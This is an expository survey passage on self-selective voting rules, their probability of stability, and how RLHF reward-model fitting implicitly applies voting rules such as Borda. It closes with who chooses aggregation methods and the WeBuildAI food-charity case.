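
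A family of rules is *selection-closed* if, at every profile and on every finite menu of neutral rules, each family member on the menu chooses a member of the family under at least one way of breaking ties. When the family has only one rule, this condition is universal self-selectivity.

Şenocak's four voters from earlier, who rank b a c, a c b, c b a and a b c, show the difference. Borda chooses a and the Condorcet-type rule chooses b. When the menu contains only these two rules, each chooses the other, so the pair passes as a family although neither rule chooses itself. The pair fails when the menu instead contains the Condorcet-type rule and the dictatorship of the third voter, which would choose c. The voters split two to two between b and c, so both rules on the menu qualify under the Condorcet-type rule. With an even number of options the second voter decides, and he prefers c to b,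 so he picks the dictatorship, which is outside the family.

The family of all neutral rules passes trivially, because there is nothing outside it to choose. Koray and Şenocak prove that any smaller family is selection-closed if and only if all its members are dictatorships or anti-dictatorships. The proof in Şenocak's thesis uses a rule that picks voter 1's favourite when the number of options is odd and her least-liked option when it is even. If a selection-closed family contains this alternating rule, it must also contain every neutral rule that doesn't pick voter 1's favourite at some profile with an odd number of options. At such a profile, voter 1 prefers the alternating rule to the other rule. But a vote between the two rules has only two options, so the alternating rule picks the one she likes less, which is the other rule. This covers most neutral rules, and a similar step covers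 the rest.

The rest of the proof shows that any family with a member that isn't self-selective contains the alternating rule. Such a member rejects itself on some menu. Şenocak replaces each rival on that menu with a copy that behaves like the original when the number of options equals the number of alternatives or the number of rules, and like the alternating rule for almost every other number. The member still rejects itself, so it chooses one of the copies, and that copy must belong to the family. On a menu of a different size, the copy chooses the alternating rule. Like Koray and Slinko, Şenocak suggests excluding such unnatural rivals.

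### A test that Borda passes and plurality fails

Koray and Şenocak also define a weaker test for families of rules. Each family they compare consists of all the single-winner versions of one rule that can have several winners. A family is *weakly selection-closed* if, for every profile and every finite set of neutral rules from outside the family, each member can be put on a menu with those rules and other members so that every member on the menu chooses itself. Each may use a different way of breaking ties to do so.

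Borda benefits from such help. Take the three voters who rank a b c d e, a b c d e and e b c d a. Borda chooses b, and in a vote against the dictatorship of voter 1, which chooses a, it loses by two votes to one. Now suppose that Borda brings along two other versions of itself, which differ only in how they break ties. Since b wins outright at this profile, all three versions choose b, and the voters can rank them in any order. Suppose they all use the same order:

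| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dictatorship | Borda 1 | Borda 2 | Borda 3 |
| 2 | dictatorship | Borda 1 | Borda 2 | Borda 3 |
| 3 | Borda 1 | Borda 2 | Borda 3 | dictatorship |

Borda 1 gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and the dictatorship gets 6, so Borda 1 chooses itself. Borda 2 or Borda 3 can also choose itself if the voters rank it first among the three Borda rules.

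Şenocak proves a theorem about scoring rules, which give each alternative points according to its place on each ballot. The theorem covers scoring rules whose existing places keep their points when another place is added at the bottom. The single-winner versions of such a rule are weakly selection-closed if and only if the rule is *strict*, meaning that every place earns more points than the one below it. Borda meets both conditions if a first place earns 0 points, a second place −1, a third place −2 and so on, which produces the same winners as the usual count.

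Plurality isn't strict, because second place and last place both earn zero points, and adding allies doesn't help it. Suppose five voters rank the options x y w z, x y z w, y w z x, z y w x and w y z x. Every version of plurality chooses x, which has two first places, but the last three voters prefer y, which Borda chooses. If Borda competes as the outside rule, those three voters rank Borda first no matter how many versions of plurality are on the menu.

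The Condorcet family also fails. In Şenocak's example, three voters rank a c b, two rank b a c, and one ranks c b a. Every version of the Condorcet rule chooses a, because a beats c by 5 to 1 and ties with b, while b loses to c by 4 to 2. The outside rule is the dictatorship of a voter who ranks b first. In the vote on rules, this dictatorship ties 3 to 3 with every Condorcet version. No rule on the menu chooses c, which would have beaten b, so the dictatorship is also a Condorcet winner. One version of the Condorcet rule picks whichever Condorcet winner the first voter likes least, so it picks the dictatorship.

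Passing the weak test isn't a strong reason to prefer Borda. Borda passes because adding near-copies of it to the ballot raises its score relative to its rivals, which critics usually count as a fault. Koray's original test didn't allow the same rule to be entered several times, but three versions of Borda that differ only in their tie-breakers come close to that. The test is also easy to pass in other ways. Şenocak notes that the family of all neutral rules except one passes, whichever rule is left out.

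### Rules that return a ranking

In *Hyper-stable social welfare functions*, Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver (2015) extend the idea to rules that return a full ranking of the alternatives. To apply such a rule to its own output, they treat every possible ranking as an option and derive each voter's preferences over rankings from her ballot. A voter who ranks a b c prefers a c b to c a b, because a c b agrees with her on every pair that c a b does, and on one more. A rule is *hyper-stable* if the ranking it returns, with any ties suitably broken, also comes first when the group uses the rule to rank all the rankings. This must hold for all preferences over rankings that fit the voters' ballots. Any ranking rule that is self-selective in a sense similar to Koray's must be hyper-stable. No scoring rule is hyper-stable for every number of alternatives, and the Copeland rule also fails. One rule that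 passes places x at least as high as y whenever a chain of majority victories leads from x to y. When three alternatives form a majority cycle, this rule ranks them as tied, which is part of the reason it passes. In *Hyper-stable collective rankings*, Lainé (2015) also finds rules that pass a test of this kind without being dictatorial.

### Lotteries that reproduce themselves

A rule that is both neutral and anonymous must sometimes settle ties by chance. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) therefore studies rules that give each alternative a probability. Ordinary voting rules are the special case in which the winner always has probability 1.

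If such a rule had to choose itself with certainty, Koray's theorem would apply again. Hermida-Rivera instead lets the vote on rules end in a lottery over rules, as long as that lottery is equivalent to the rule the group started with.

Let $\sigma$ be a neutral rule that returns lotteries. Suppose that it is equivalent to drawing an ordinary neutral rule $s$ with probability $\delta(s)$ and then using the rule drawn:

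$$\sigma = \sum_s \delta(s)\, s.$$

The rule $\sigma$ is *self-equivalent* at a profile if there is a lottery $\delta$ of this kind such that, on every finite menu containing all the rules in the lottery, $\sigma$ chooses each rule $s$ with probability $\delta(s)$ under at least one way of breaking ties. So any rule on the menu that isn't in the lottery must get probability 0. A rule is self-equivalent if it is self-equivalent at every profile.

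Hermida-Rivera proves that the only self-equivalent rule that is anonymous, neutral, efficient and monotonic is *uniform random dictatorship*, which draws one voter at random, with equal chances for all, and chooses that voter's favourite. For lotteries, efficient means that an inefficient alternative has no chance of winning, and monotonic means that an alternative's probability never falls when voters change their rankings without moving any other alternative above it.

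His example has four voters:

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |
| 4 | y | z | x |

Under plurality, y wins with probability 1, because it has two first places and the others have one each. Any lottery over rules that is equivalent to plurality can therefore contain only rules that choose y at this profile. If a rival rule that chooses x is added, voters 1 and 3 rank it first, because they prefer x to y. Voters 2 and 4 each rank a rule that chooses y first. If they pick the same rule, it ties with the rival and each wins with probability 1/2; otherwise the rival wins outright. In both cases plurality gives the rival a chance of winning, when it should have none.

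Borda and the Condorcet rule also choose y, and the same rival defeats them. Two voters rank the rival first and two rank it last, so its Borda score is the average for the menu. The rules in the lottery must tie for the highest score, since each must win with positive probability. Because their scores are equal and the rival's is the average, the rival ties with them.

Uniform random dictatorship applies each of the four individual dictatorships with probability 1/4, so it chooses y with probability 1/2 and x and z with probability 1/4 each. Suppose the menu of rules includes these four dictatorships. No rule can give a voter anything better than her favourite, so each voter can rank her own dictatorship first. Voter 2 is indifferent between his own dictatorship and voter 4's, which also chooses y, but he can break the tie in favour of his own. When the group draws a voter at random to choose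 the rule, each dictatorship wins with probability 1/4, as required.

The probabilities of x, y and z don't depend on this way of breaking ties. If voter 2 ranks plurality first instead of his own dictatorship, plurality may win the vote on rules, but plurality also chooses y.

### Why every voter gets the same chance

Hermida-Rivera's proof resembles the proof of Koray's theorem. Self-equivalence, neutrality and monotonicity imply a form of independence under which removing alternatives with no chance of winning does not change the lottery.

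Next, removing any alternative, even one that could have won, never lowers the probability of those that remain. Suppose we first move the alternative to the bottom of every ballot. By monotonicity, the others don't lose any probability. Everybody now prefers them to it, so it is inefficient and has no chance of winning. Removing it therefore leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

A group's *weight* is the probability that its favourite wins when there are two options and everyone else prefers the other one. Suppose the voters form three blocs that rank the alternatives a b c, b c a and c a b. If b drops out, only the first bloc prefers a to c, so a wins with a probability equal to that bloc's weight. With b available, a's probability can't be higher than this, and another step in the proof shows that it can't be lower. The same holds for b and the second bloc, and for c and the third,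 so the three weights add up to 1. The first two blocs together have a weight of 1 minus the third bloc's weight, so the weight of a combined group is the sum of its parts' weights.

The proof of Koray's theorem used this same cycle to concentrate all power in one voter. In that proof a bloc either prevailed or didn't, but here a bloc can have any weight between 0 and 1, and anonymity gives each of the $n$ voters a weight of $1/n$.

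### Is random dictatorship a good rule?

Uniform random dictatorship treats all voters alike. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a voter's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets her first choice. Hermida-Rivera cites Allan Gibbard's 1977 result that, with at least three alternatives, only lotteries over dictatorships are both efficient and strategy-proof. Uniform random dictatorship is the only one of these that is also anonymous, so the link between self-selection and honest voting carries over to lotteries.

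The outcomes can be much worse than those of ordinary rules. Among the nineteen voters from the first example, d would win with probability 6/19, or about 32%, although thirteen of them rank it last. The Condorcet winner, b, would win with probability 4/19, or about 21%. With a hundred voters, an alternative that one voter ranks first and all the others rank last would win with probability 1/100. The efficiency condition doesn't prevent this, because that one voter prefers it to every other alternative.

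Random dictatorship also never chooses a compromise that no voter ranks first. The three voters who rank a b c d e, a b c d e and e b c d a all put b second. Borda chooses b, while random dictatorship chooses a with probability 2/3 and e with probability 1/3. Over many small decisions this may be fair, since each camp gets its way in proportion to its size. The rule is harder to defend for a single decision with serious consequences.

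Self-equivalence is also a weaker form of stability than its name suggests. The menu contains only ordinary rules, so voters never compare the lottery with a rule that gives a certain result. In the last example, plurality would choose a for certain, which the first two voters prefer to getting a with probability 2/3. If the group used random dictatorship to choose between random dictatorship and plurality, it would pick plurality with probability 2/3. When a vote on rules ends in a lottery over dictatorships, it is equivalent to random dictatorship only until the draw. If the group keeps the chosen rule for later decisions, one person makes them all, whereas random dictatorship would draw a new voter each time.

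Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that accepts his four conditions and wants stability must either use uniform random dictatorship or use a different rule to decide on changes to its voting rule, as in Barberà and Jackson's two-rule constitutions.

### How often common rules choose themselves

Koray's theorem needs only one profile at which a rule fails, and such profiles may be rare. How rare they are depends on how voters' rankings are distributed, for which there are two standard assumptions.

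- Under *Impartial Culture*, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, and all rankings are equally likely.
- Under *Impartial Anonymous Culture*, what matters is how many voters hold each ranking, and all possible sets of these numbers are equally likely. With eleven voters and three alternatives there are 4,368 such sets.

These assumptions describe very different electorates. Suppose 101 people vote on two options. Under Impartial Culture, the winner gets more than 60% of the vote only about 5% of the time, because voters' independent choices nearly balance out. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, this happens about 80% of the time.

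Diss and Merlin (2010), in *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules*, used Impartial Culture to study a menu of plurality, Borda and antiplurality. Under *antiplurality*, the alternative that the fewest voters rank last wins. They call a menu *stable* if at least one of its rules chooses itself at every profile, and they derive a probability that this menu is stable. Unlike Koray, they don't assume that voters rank rules by their results. If voters are equally likely to rank the three rules in any order, each rule chooses itself one time in three in a large electorate, because a neutral rule favours none of them and ties are negligible. When all three rules choose the same winner, exactly one of them has chosen itself.

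In *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, Diss, Louichi and colleagues analyse the same menu but return to Koray's assumption that voters rank rules by their results. They use Impartial Anonymous Culture with three alternatives and a very large number of voters. The published version, *An example of probability computations under the IAC assumption* (2012), also discusses how the probability changes when voters don't rank rules by their results.

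In one of their examples, with eleven voters, the three rules have three different winners, so each rule chooses itself, as in the example with nineteen voters.

When two of the three rules have the same winner, the result depends on how one counts ballots with ties. Koray lets voters break the ties in whatever way helps the rule under test. Diss and colleagues use two other methods, one of which gives a point to every rule a voter ranks first and nothing to the others. All three rules then amount to a majority vote between two outcomes, and at least one of the rules that pick the winning outcome has chosen itself. The menu is therefore stable at every profile, and this depends little on which rules are on it.

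Their other method divides the points equally between tied rules, and here stability can fail. Their example has 41 voters:

| Number of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a | b | c |
| 10 | a | c | b |
| 10 | c | a | b |
| 8 | c | b | a |
| 3 | b | c | a |

Plurality and Borda both choose a. Under Borda, a gets 50 points and c gets 49. Antiplurality chooses c, because ten voters rank c last and eleven rank a last. In the vote on rules, 21 voters prefer antiplurality and 20 prefer the other two. Everyone is indifferent between plurality and Borda, since both choose a. Borda chooses antiplurality, which gets 42 points to 40.5 for each of the others. Plurality also chooses antiplurality, by 21 points to 10 for each of the others. Under antiplurality, antiplurality gets 21 points and the others get 30.5 each, so none of the three rules chooses itself. Borda would pass with Koray's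 treatment of ties, because if every voter ranks Borda directly above plurality, Borda gets 61 points and antiplurality gets 42.

More generally, suppose that Borda and plurality agree on a winner, antiplurality chooses another, and a share $\alpha$ of the voters prefer the first winner. With shared points, plurality chooses itself if $\alpha$ is more than 2/3, Borda if it is more than 1/2, and antiplurality if it is less than 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, none of the three chooses itself, as in the example with 41 voters, where $\alpha$ is 20/41, or about 0.49.

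These conditions are linear inequalities in the numbers of voters who hold each of the six possible rankings. In a large electorate, the probability of a case is therefore the volume of the region that satisfies its inequalities, as a share of the volume of all possible cases. Diss and colleagues obtain these results:

| Winners under the three rules | Probability | Probability that no rule chooses itself |
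|---|---|---|
| All three rules agree | 52.3% | 0 |
| Borda and plurality agree, antiplurality differs | 30.1% | 1.8% |
| Borda and antiplurality agree, plurality differs | 16.4% | 0 |
| All three rules differ | 1.2% | 0 |

With three alternatives, an alternative's Borda score is the sum of its plurality and antiplurality scores, so when plurality and antiplurality choose the same alternative, Borda chooses it too. The overall probability that at least one rule chooses itself is 98.17%.

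More than half of the 98% comes from cases where all three rules have the same winner. The voters are then indifferent among the rules, and Diss and colleagues break the tie in favour of the rule in use. These cases, together with those where all three winners differ, mean that each rule chooses itself at least 53.5% of the time. The 98% is the probability that some rule on the menu chooses itself, which may not be the rule the group uses.

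For real electorates, the calculation is mainly useful as a warning against reading too much into Koray's theorem. With three alternatives and a few familiar rules as rivals, an electorate doesn't have to be unusual for one of the rules to choose itself. But a country's voters are not a random draw from all possible electorates, because their preferences follow parties, regions and interests, and change slowly. If they are divided like the 41 above, the country's elections may repeatedly fall into the unstable 1.8%. With more candidates, the rules can also disagree in more ways. Estimating how often a particular group's rule would reject itself would require data on that group's rankings.

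### Does self-selection discourage strategic voting?

Diss (2015), in *Strategic manipulability of self-selective social choice rules*, calculates how often voters can gain by lying under Borda, Copeland and plurality with three alternatives when the rule must also be self-selective. Requiring self-selectivity sharply reduces the probability of successful manipulation, both by single voters and by groups acting together. In an earlier version of the paper, Diss finds Borda more vulnerable to groups than the other two rules, while plurality seems more vulnerable to single voters once the electorate exceeds a certain size.

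Plurality shows why the two properties are related. If it chooses x and rejects itself in favour of a single rival that chooses y, a majority prefers y to x. The same majority could make y win the original election by ranking it first. In the five-voter example where plurality rejected itself in favour of Borda, the voters who ranked z and w first could have made y win by switching to it. A group can therefore manipulate plurality at any profile where it loses such a vote, and requiring self-selection excludes those profiles.

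Voters can still manipulate some elections. Suppose that among thirteen voters, five rank x first, four rank y x z, two rank z y x, and two rank z x y. Plurality chooses x, which also beats y by 7 to 6 and z by 9 to 4 head to head, so plurality can choose itself on any menu. But if the two voters who rank z y x put y first instead, y wins by six first places to five.

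## 2017 to 2026: how AI training combines feedback, and who picks the method

In the elections described so far, the voters know which rule they are using. When people judge the outputs of an AI model, the rule is often a by-product of the statistical method that turns their judgments into a training signal. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) described an early version, and developers later used RLHF to train chatbots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF had by then become the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their language models more capable and controllable.

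### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published in June 2026, describe how developers usually fit the reward model. Each rater picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer pools these comparisons and uses them to give each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The fit usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

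$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

If 70% of the comparisons between two responses favour $y$, the formula gives 70% when $y$ scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With more than two responses, there may be no set of scores that matches every percentage. The developer then uses maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

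When the developer trains the language model on these scores, a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ determines how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the two responses above were equally likely at first. With $\beta = 1$, the one that 70% of raters prefer becomes 2.3 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 5$, it becomes 69 times as likely, so the model hardly ever gives the answer that 30% of raters prefer.

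Pooling the raters' answers implicitly chooses a voting rule. A 70% result could mean that every rater is unsure and picks $y$ seven times out of ten, or that 70% of the raters are certain $y$ is better and 30% are certain it is worse. Both cases produce the same data and the same scores. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as noisy measurements of one underlying quality, but in the second case, fitting the model means settling a disagreement between two groups of people.

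### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' judgments but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. They proved that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response wins a comparison.

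The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Under these conditions, the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable are those for which each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and describe the 2023 theorem as a restatement for RLHF.

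Suppose the nineteen voters from the first section are raters, a, b, c and d are four responses to a prompt, and every rater compares every pair. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives these scores:

| Response | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 36 of 57 | 0.42 | 2 |
| b | 33 of 57 | 0.25 | 3 |
| c | 27 of 57 | −0.08 | 1 |
| d | 18 of 57 | −0.59 | 0 |

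The language model learns to prefer a, the Borda winner. The scores imply that 54% of raters would choose a over b, but only 47% do.

A small change that looks like data cleaning changes the winner, even though the raters' opinions stay the same. When several raters have judged the same pair, the developer can keep only the majority's choice and discard the size of the majority. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, so b gets the highest score because it wins all three of its contests. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems discard the size of the majority, on the view that disagreement among raters is noise.

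The selection of responses also matters, because near-copies can change a Borda result, as they did in votes on rules. Suppose five of seven raters rank three responses a b c and two rank them b c a. Response a wins 10 of its 14 comparisons and b wins 9. If the language model adds a near-copy of c, a wins 15 of 21 comparisons and b wins 16, so b takes the lead even though nobody ranked c first. Near-copies are common because a language model tends to phrase the same answer in many ways. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that are similar to others. In the example, a leads again if the two versions of c share the weight of one response. But somebody has to define how similar two responses must be for this to apply.

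Borda scores also ignore how much a result matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from this information and the other 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so training removes it. If the 20% gained only two units each, the comparisons would be the same, but the average would be −0.4 and removing the information would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit.

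Another consequence is that raters may have a reason to lie. Four of the nineteen raters rank the responses b a c d. If two of those four report b c d a instead, the Borda total of a falls from 36 to 32, below b's 33, and their favourite, b, wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on real data. They used a public set of comparisons in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness labels for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. They nearly halved the last figure, to 13.4%, by estimating a range of possible scores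 for each response and using the low end. This is in effect a different aggregation rule, one that gives more weight to the harshest judgments. It slightly reduced accuracy at picking the more helpful response on ordinary prompts, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

### A unanimous preference that the reward model reverses

The Borda theorem lets every response have its own score. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features and the fit determines only the weights. They tested it against two axioms:

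- *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the first one scores higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* applies when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model is able to produce it. The scores must then produce that ranking.

The ordinary Borda rule meets the first axiom but not the second. With the nineteen raters, the majority ranking is b a c d, but Borda puts a first. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score must be a weighted sum of features, fitting by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model can violate both axioms. The same is true if the developer instead uses any of a wide class of other penalties for wrong predictions.

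Their proof uses six responses with two features each. With specific numbers, the example looks like this:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1.51 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 1.44 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Three quarters of the raters rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the remaining quarter rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Every rater prefers c′ to c, but the fitted weights are about 0.71 for the first feature and 0.08 for the second, so c scores higher than c′.

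Both groups prefer c′ to c, but for different reasons. The larger group likes both features and cares most about the second, and c′ has slightly more of the second. The smaller group dislikes the first feature, and c′ has slightly less of it. A single pair of weights has to fit all the comparisons, most of which involve the much larger differences between the a, b and c responses. Fitting those comparisons gives a positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second, which puts c′ below c. The result also violates the second axiom, because weights of 1 and 3 would have produced the majority ranking, a a′ b b′ c′ c.

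Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair satisfies the second axiom but not the first. In this setting, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Among the remaining rankings that a weighted sum can produce, it chooses one by filling the places from the top down, each time picking the available response that wins the most majority contests.

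Like Koray's theorem, this result shows that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical and not meant to outperform existing methods. Fixed features and simple weights are also a simplification, since developers often train the features too. But a more flexible model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward model.

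### Making the rule explicit

A developer can avoid a hidden rule by choosing one openly. Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a step between collecting the judgments and fitting the reward model. A jury, rather than one rater, ranks several responses to each prompt. A named function $F$ combines the jurors' rankings into a collective ranking, and the developer fits the reward model to that. $F$ could be Borda, Copeland or any other method that returns a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues show one profile on which three well-known methods give three different rankings, so the choice of $F$ can change what the model learns.

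In a second version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then simulates the ratings of a representative sample of the population and combines them. If the predictions are accurate, whose views count no longer depends on who happened to do the rating.

The choice of function also affects whether people answer honestly. Conitzer and colleagues describe three raters who score a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6. If the developer takes the average, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way. A person who only wants the median to be close to their own rating never gains by lying.

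Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine these functions. If $r_i$ is the reward that rater $i$ assigns to a response, the combined reward is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of raters. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is replaced by the ordinary average, which ranks responses in the same way as the sum. As $\alpha$ becomes more negative, raters with low rewards count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off rater counts. As $\alpha$ becomes more positive, the formula approaches the reward of the best-off rater.

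Suppose one response gives each of three raters a reward of 2, and another gives them 4, 3 and 0. The second response has the higher average, 2.33 to 2. At $\alpha = -1$, the second response scores 1.03 and the first still scores 2, so the first wins. The two tie at an $\alpha$ of about −0.22. Park and colleagues justify the family of formulas with axioms from social choice theory, including one that treats all raters alike, but the axioms don't determine a value for $\alpha$.

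The method needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate that person's rewards. It also has to infer how much people care from how consistently they choose, so someone who always picks the same side of a trivial question would seem to care about it a lot.

Another approach does not give each response a single score. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, the developer trains the language model so that raters prefer its responses to those of any rival model at least half the time. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is a lottery over those responses. It always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the nineteen raters would get b. With three raters who rank the responses a b c, b c a and c a b, it gives each response a probability of 1/3.

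Halpern and colleagues present the Nash method as the best available by one measure, how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a number $\eta$ that measures how reliably they pick what benefits them more. When $\eta$ is large, the best possible average benefit can be at least about $\eta$ times what a standard reward model achieves, compared with about $\eta/2$ times what the Nash method achieves. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio lower than $\eta/2$. Someone who cares more about the worst-off rater than about the average has no reason to accept this measure, so it can't settle the choice of method either.

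Writing down $F$ or $\alpha$ lets outsiders see the rule and argue about it. It doesn't determine who should choose it.

### How AI feedback differs from an election

Results about elections do not always carry over to AI training. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings on four points:

| | Election | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an unlimited range of prompts and responses |
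| Input | Fixed voters, who can often rank everything | Raters who may be unrepresentative, each comparing a few pairs |
| Goal | One winner or a short list | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the benefit lost by a poor choice | How well the scores predict judgments of new responses |

Some axioms need rewriting for the new setting. A requirement of unanimity, for instance, must cover responses that no rater has seen and people who never took part. Other axioms matter less, such as those concerned with whether a rule might produce ties, because nobody has to be elected. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are very many alternatives. They mention a study of a simpler kind of machine learning in which about 10% of the evaluators had to act together to have a substantial effect. The two raters who lied in the earlier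 example had more influence than real raters would, because the group was small and each of them ranked every response.

Dai and Fleisig mainly object that researchers have treated RLHF almost entirely as a problem of predicting judgments of new responses. That is reasonable if raters broadly agree, but if they don't, a reward model can predict the pooled judgments well and still combine them in a way that many raters would reject.

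Dai and Fleisig also warn against concluding too much from Arrow's theorem. Mishra (2023) had used it in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* to argue that no unique voting rule exists for training AI models democratically. But a group can give up one of Arrow's conditions, as the Borda rule does with independence of irrelevant alternatives, and still treat every voter alike. Dai and Fleisig think the conditions worth keeping depend on the decision. They suggest that people can have their own version of a model where tastes differ, but that some judgments have to apply to all users.

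### Who picks the method

The procedure requires someone to recruit the raters, select the prompts and responses they compare, decide whether to keep only majority judgments, design the reward model and set $\beta$. These are all settings in a training run, so the company that runs the training makes these decisions unless it delegates them. The raters influence the scores through their answers, but in the standard procedure nobody asks them how to combine those answers.

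The choice of raters can shape the result before their feedback is combined. Mishra reports that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers' preferences, and that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Even a rule that treats all raters alike gives no weight to people the company screened out.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the raters' judgments with those of an AI model that follows a written list of principles, called a constitution. This moves the decision to whoever writes the list. Anthropic's researchers said they had put together their first one "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Some later exercises invited the public to contribute principles.

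The evidence on what developers disclose is mostly old. In October 2023, Mishra wrote that each developer's choice of voting rule was private, and that OpenAI did not report one in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about its models. We can infer little from this about the models of 2025 and 2026. The claim also seems too sweeping even for 2023, because companies had described parts of their methods in research papers. For example, Halpern and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI when they discuss the practice of keeping only majority judgments. Such papers describe particular experiments, and a company may use a different method for its released products.

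Mishra recommended that developers state their voting rule in each model's documentation, so that outsiders could compare and audit the models. He thought it would be simplest for users if all developers agreed on one rule, but added that it wasn't obvious how they could do so.

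## 2019 to 2026: proposals to let the public or the raters decide

A rule that all developers agreed on would still be the developers' choice. Since 2019, researchers and companies have run several exercises that involve raters, users or members of the public in such decisions. The exercises differ widely in how much control participants have over three separate tasks: giving the judgments, choosing the rule that combines them, and drawing up the list of rules to choose from.

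The nineteen raters who compared responses a, b, c and d could judge the responses but had no say in the use of Borda to combine their answers. A vote between Borda and the Condorcet rule would have let them choose the rule as well, but whoever left plurality and runoff off the ballot would still have decided which rules they could choose from.

### A food charity's algorithm

The most detailed exercise concerned food donations rather than language models. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that the researchers built with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. Employees had been matching donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more equally and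 reduce its employees' workload. But food for the neediest places may have to travel further, so volunteers, donors and recipients had reason to disagree about the algorithm.

All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. The charity recruited the others with an email to its contact list, and the researchers took five to eight people from each group. There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Fifteen of them completed every individual session over a year, for which they received $10 an hour.

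Each participant first chose which recipient should get a donation in each of 40 to 50 imaginary pairs. Eight factors described each recipient, including the volunteer's travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these answers to fit a model of the participant's views, which scored each recipient by a weighted sum of the factors. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and then pick whichever model represented them better. Ten of the fifteen picked the fitted model. One of the other five kept his handwritten rule even though it predicted only 76% of his choices on new pairs, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought a policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

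When a donation arrives, all the models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. An employee then sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

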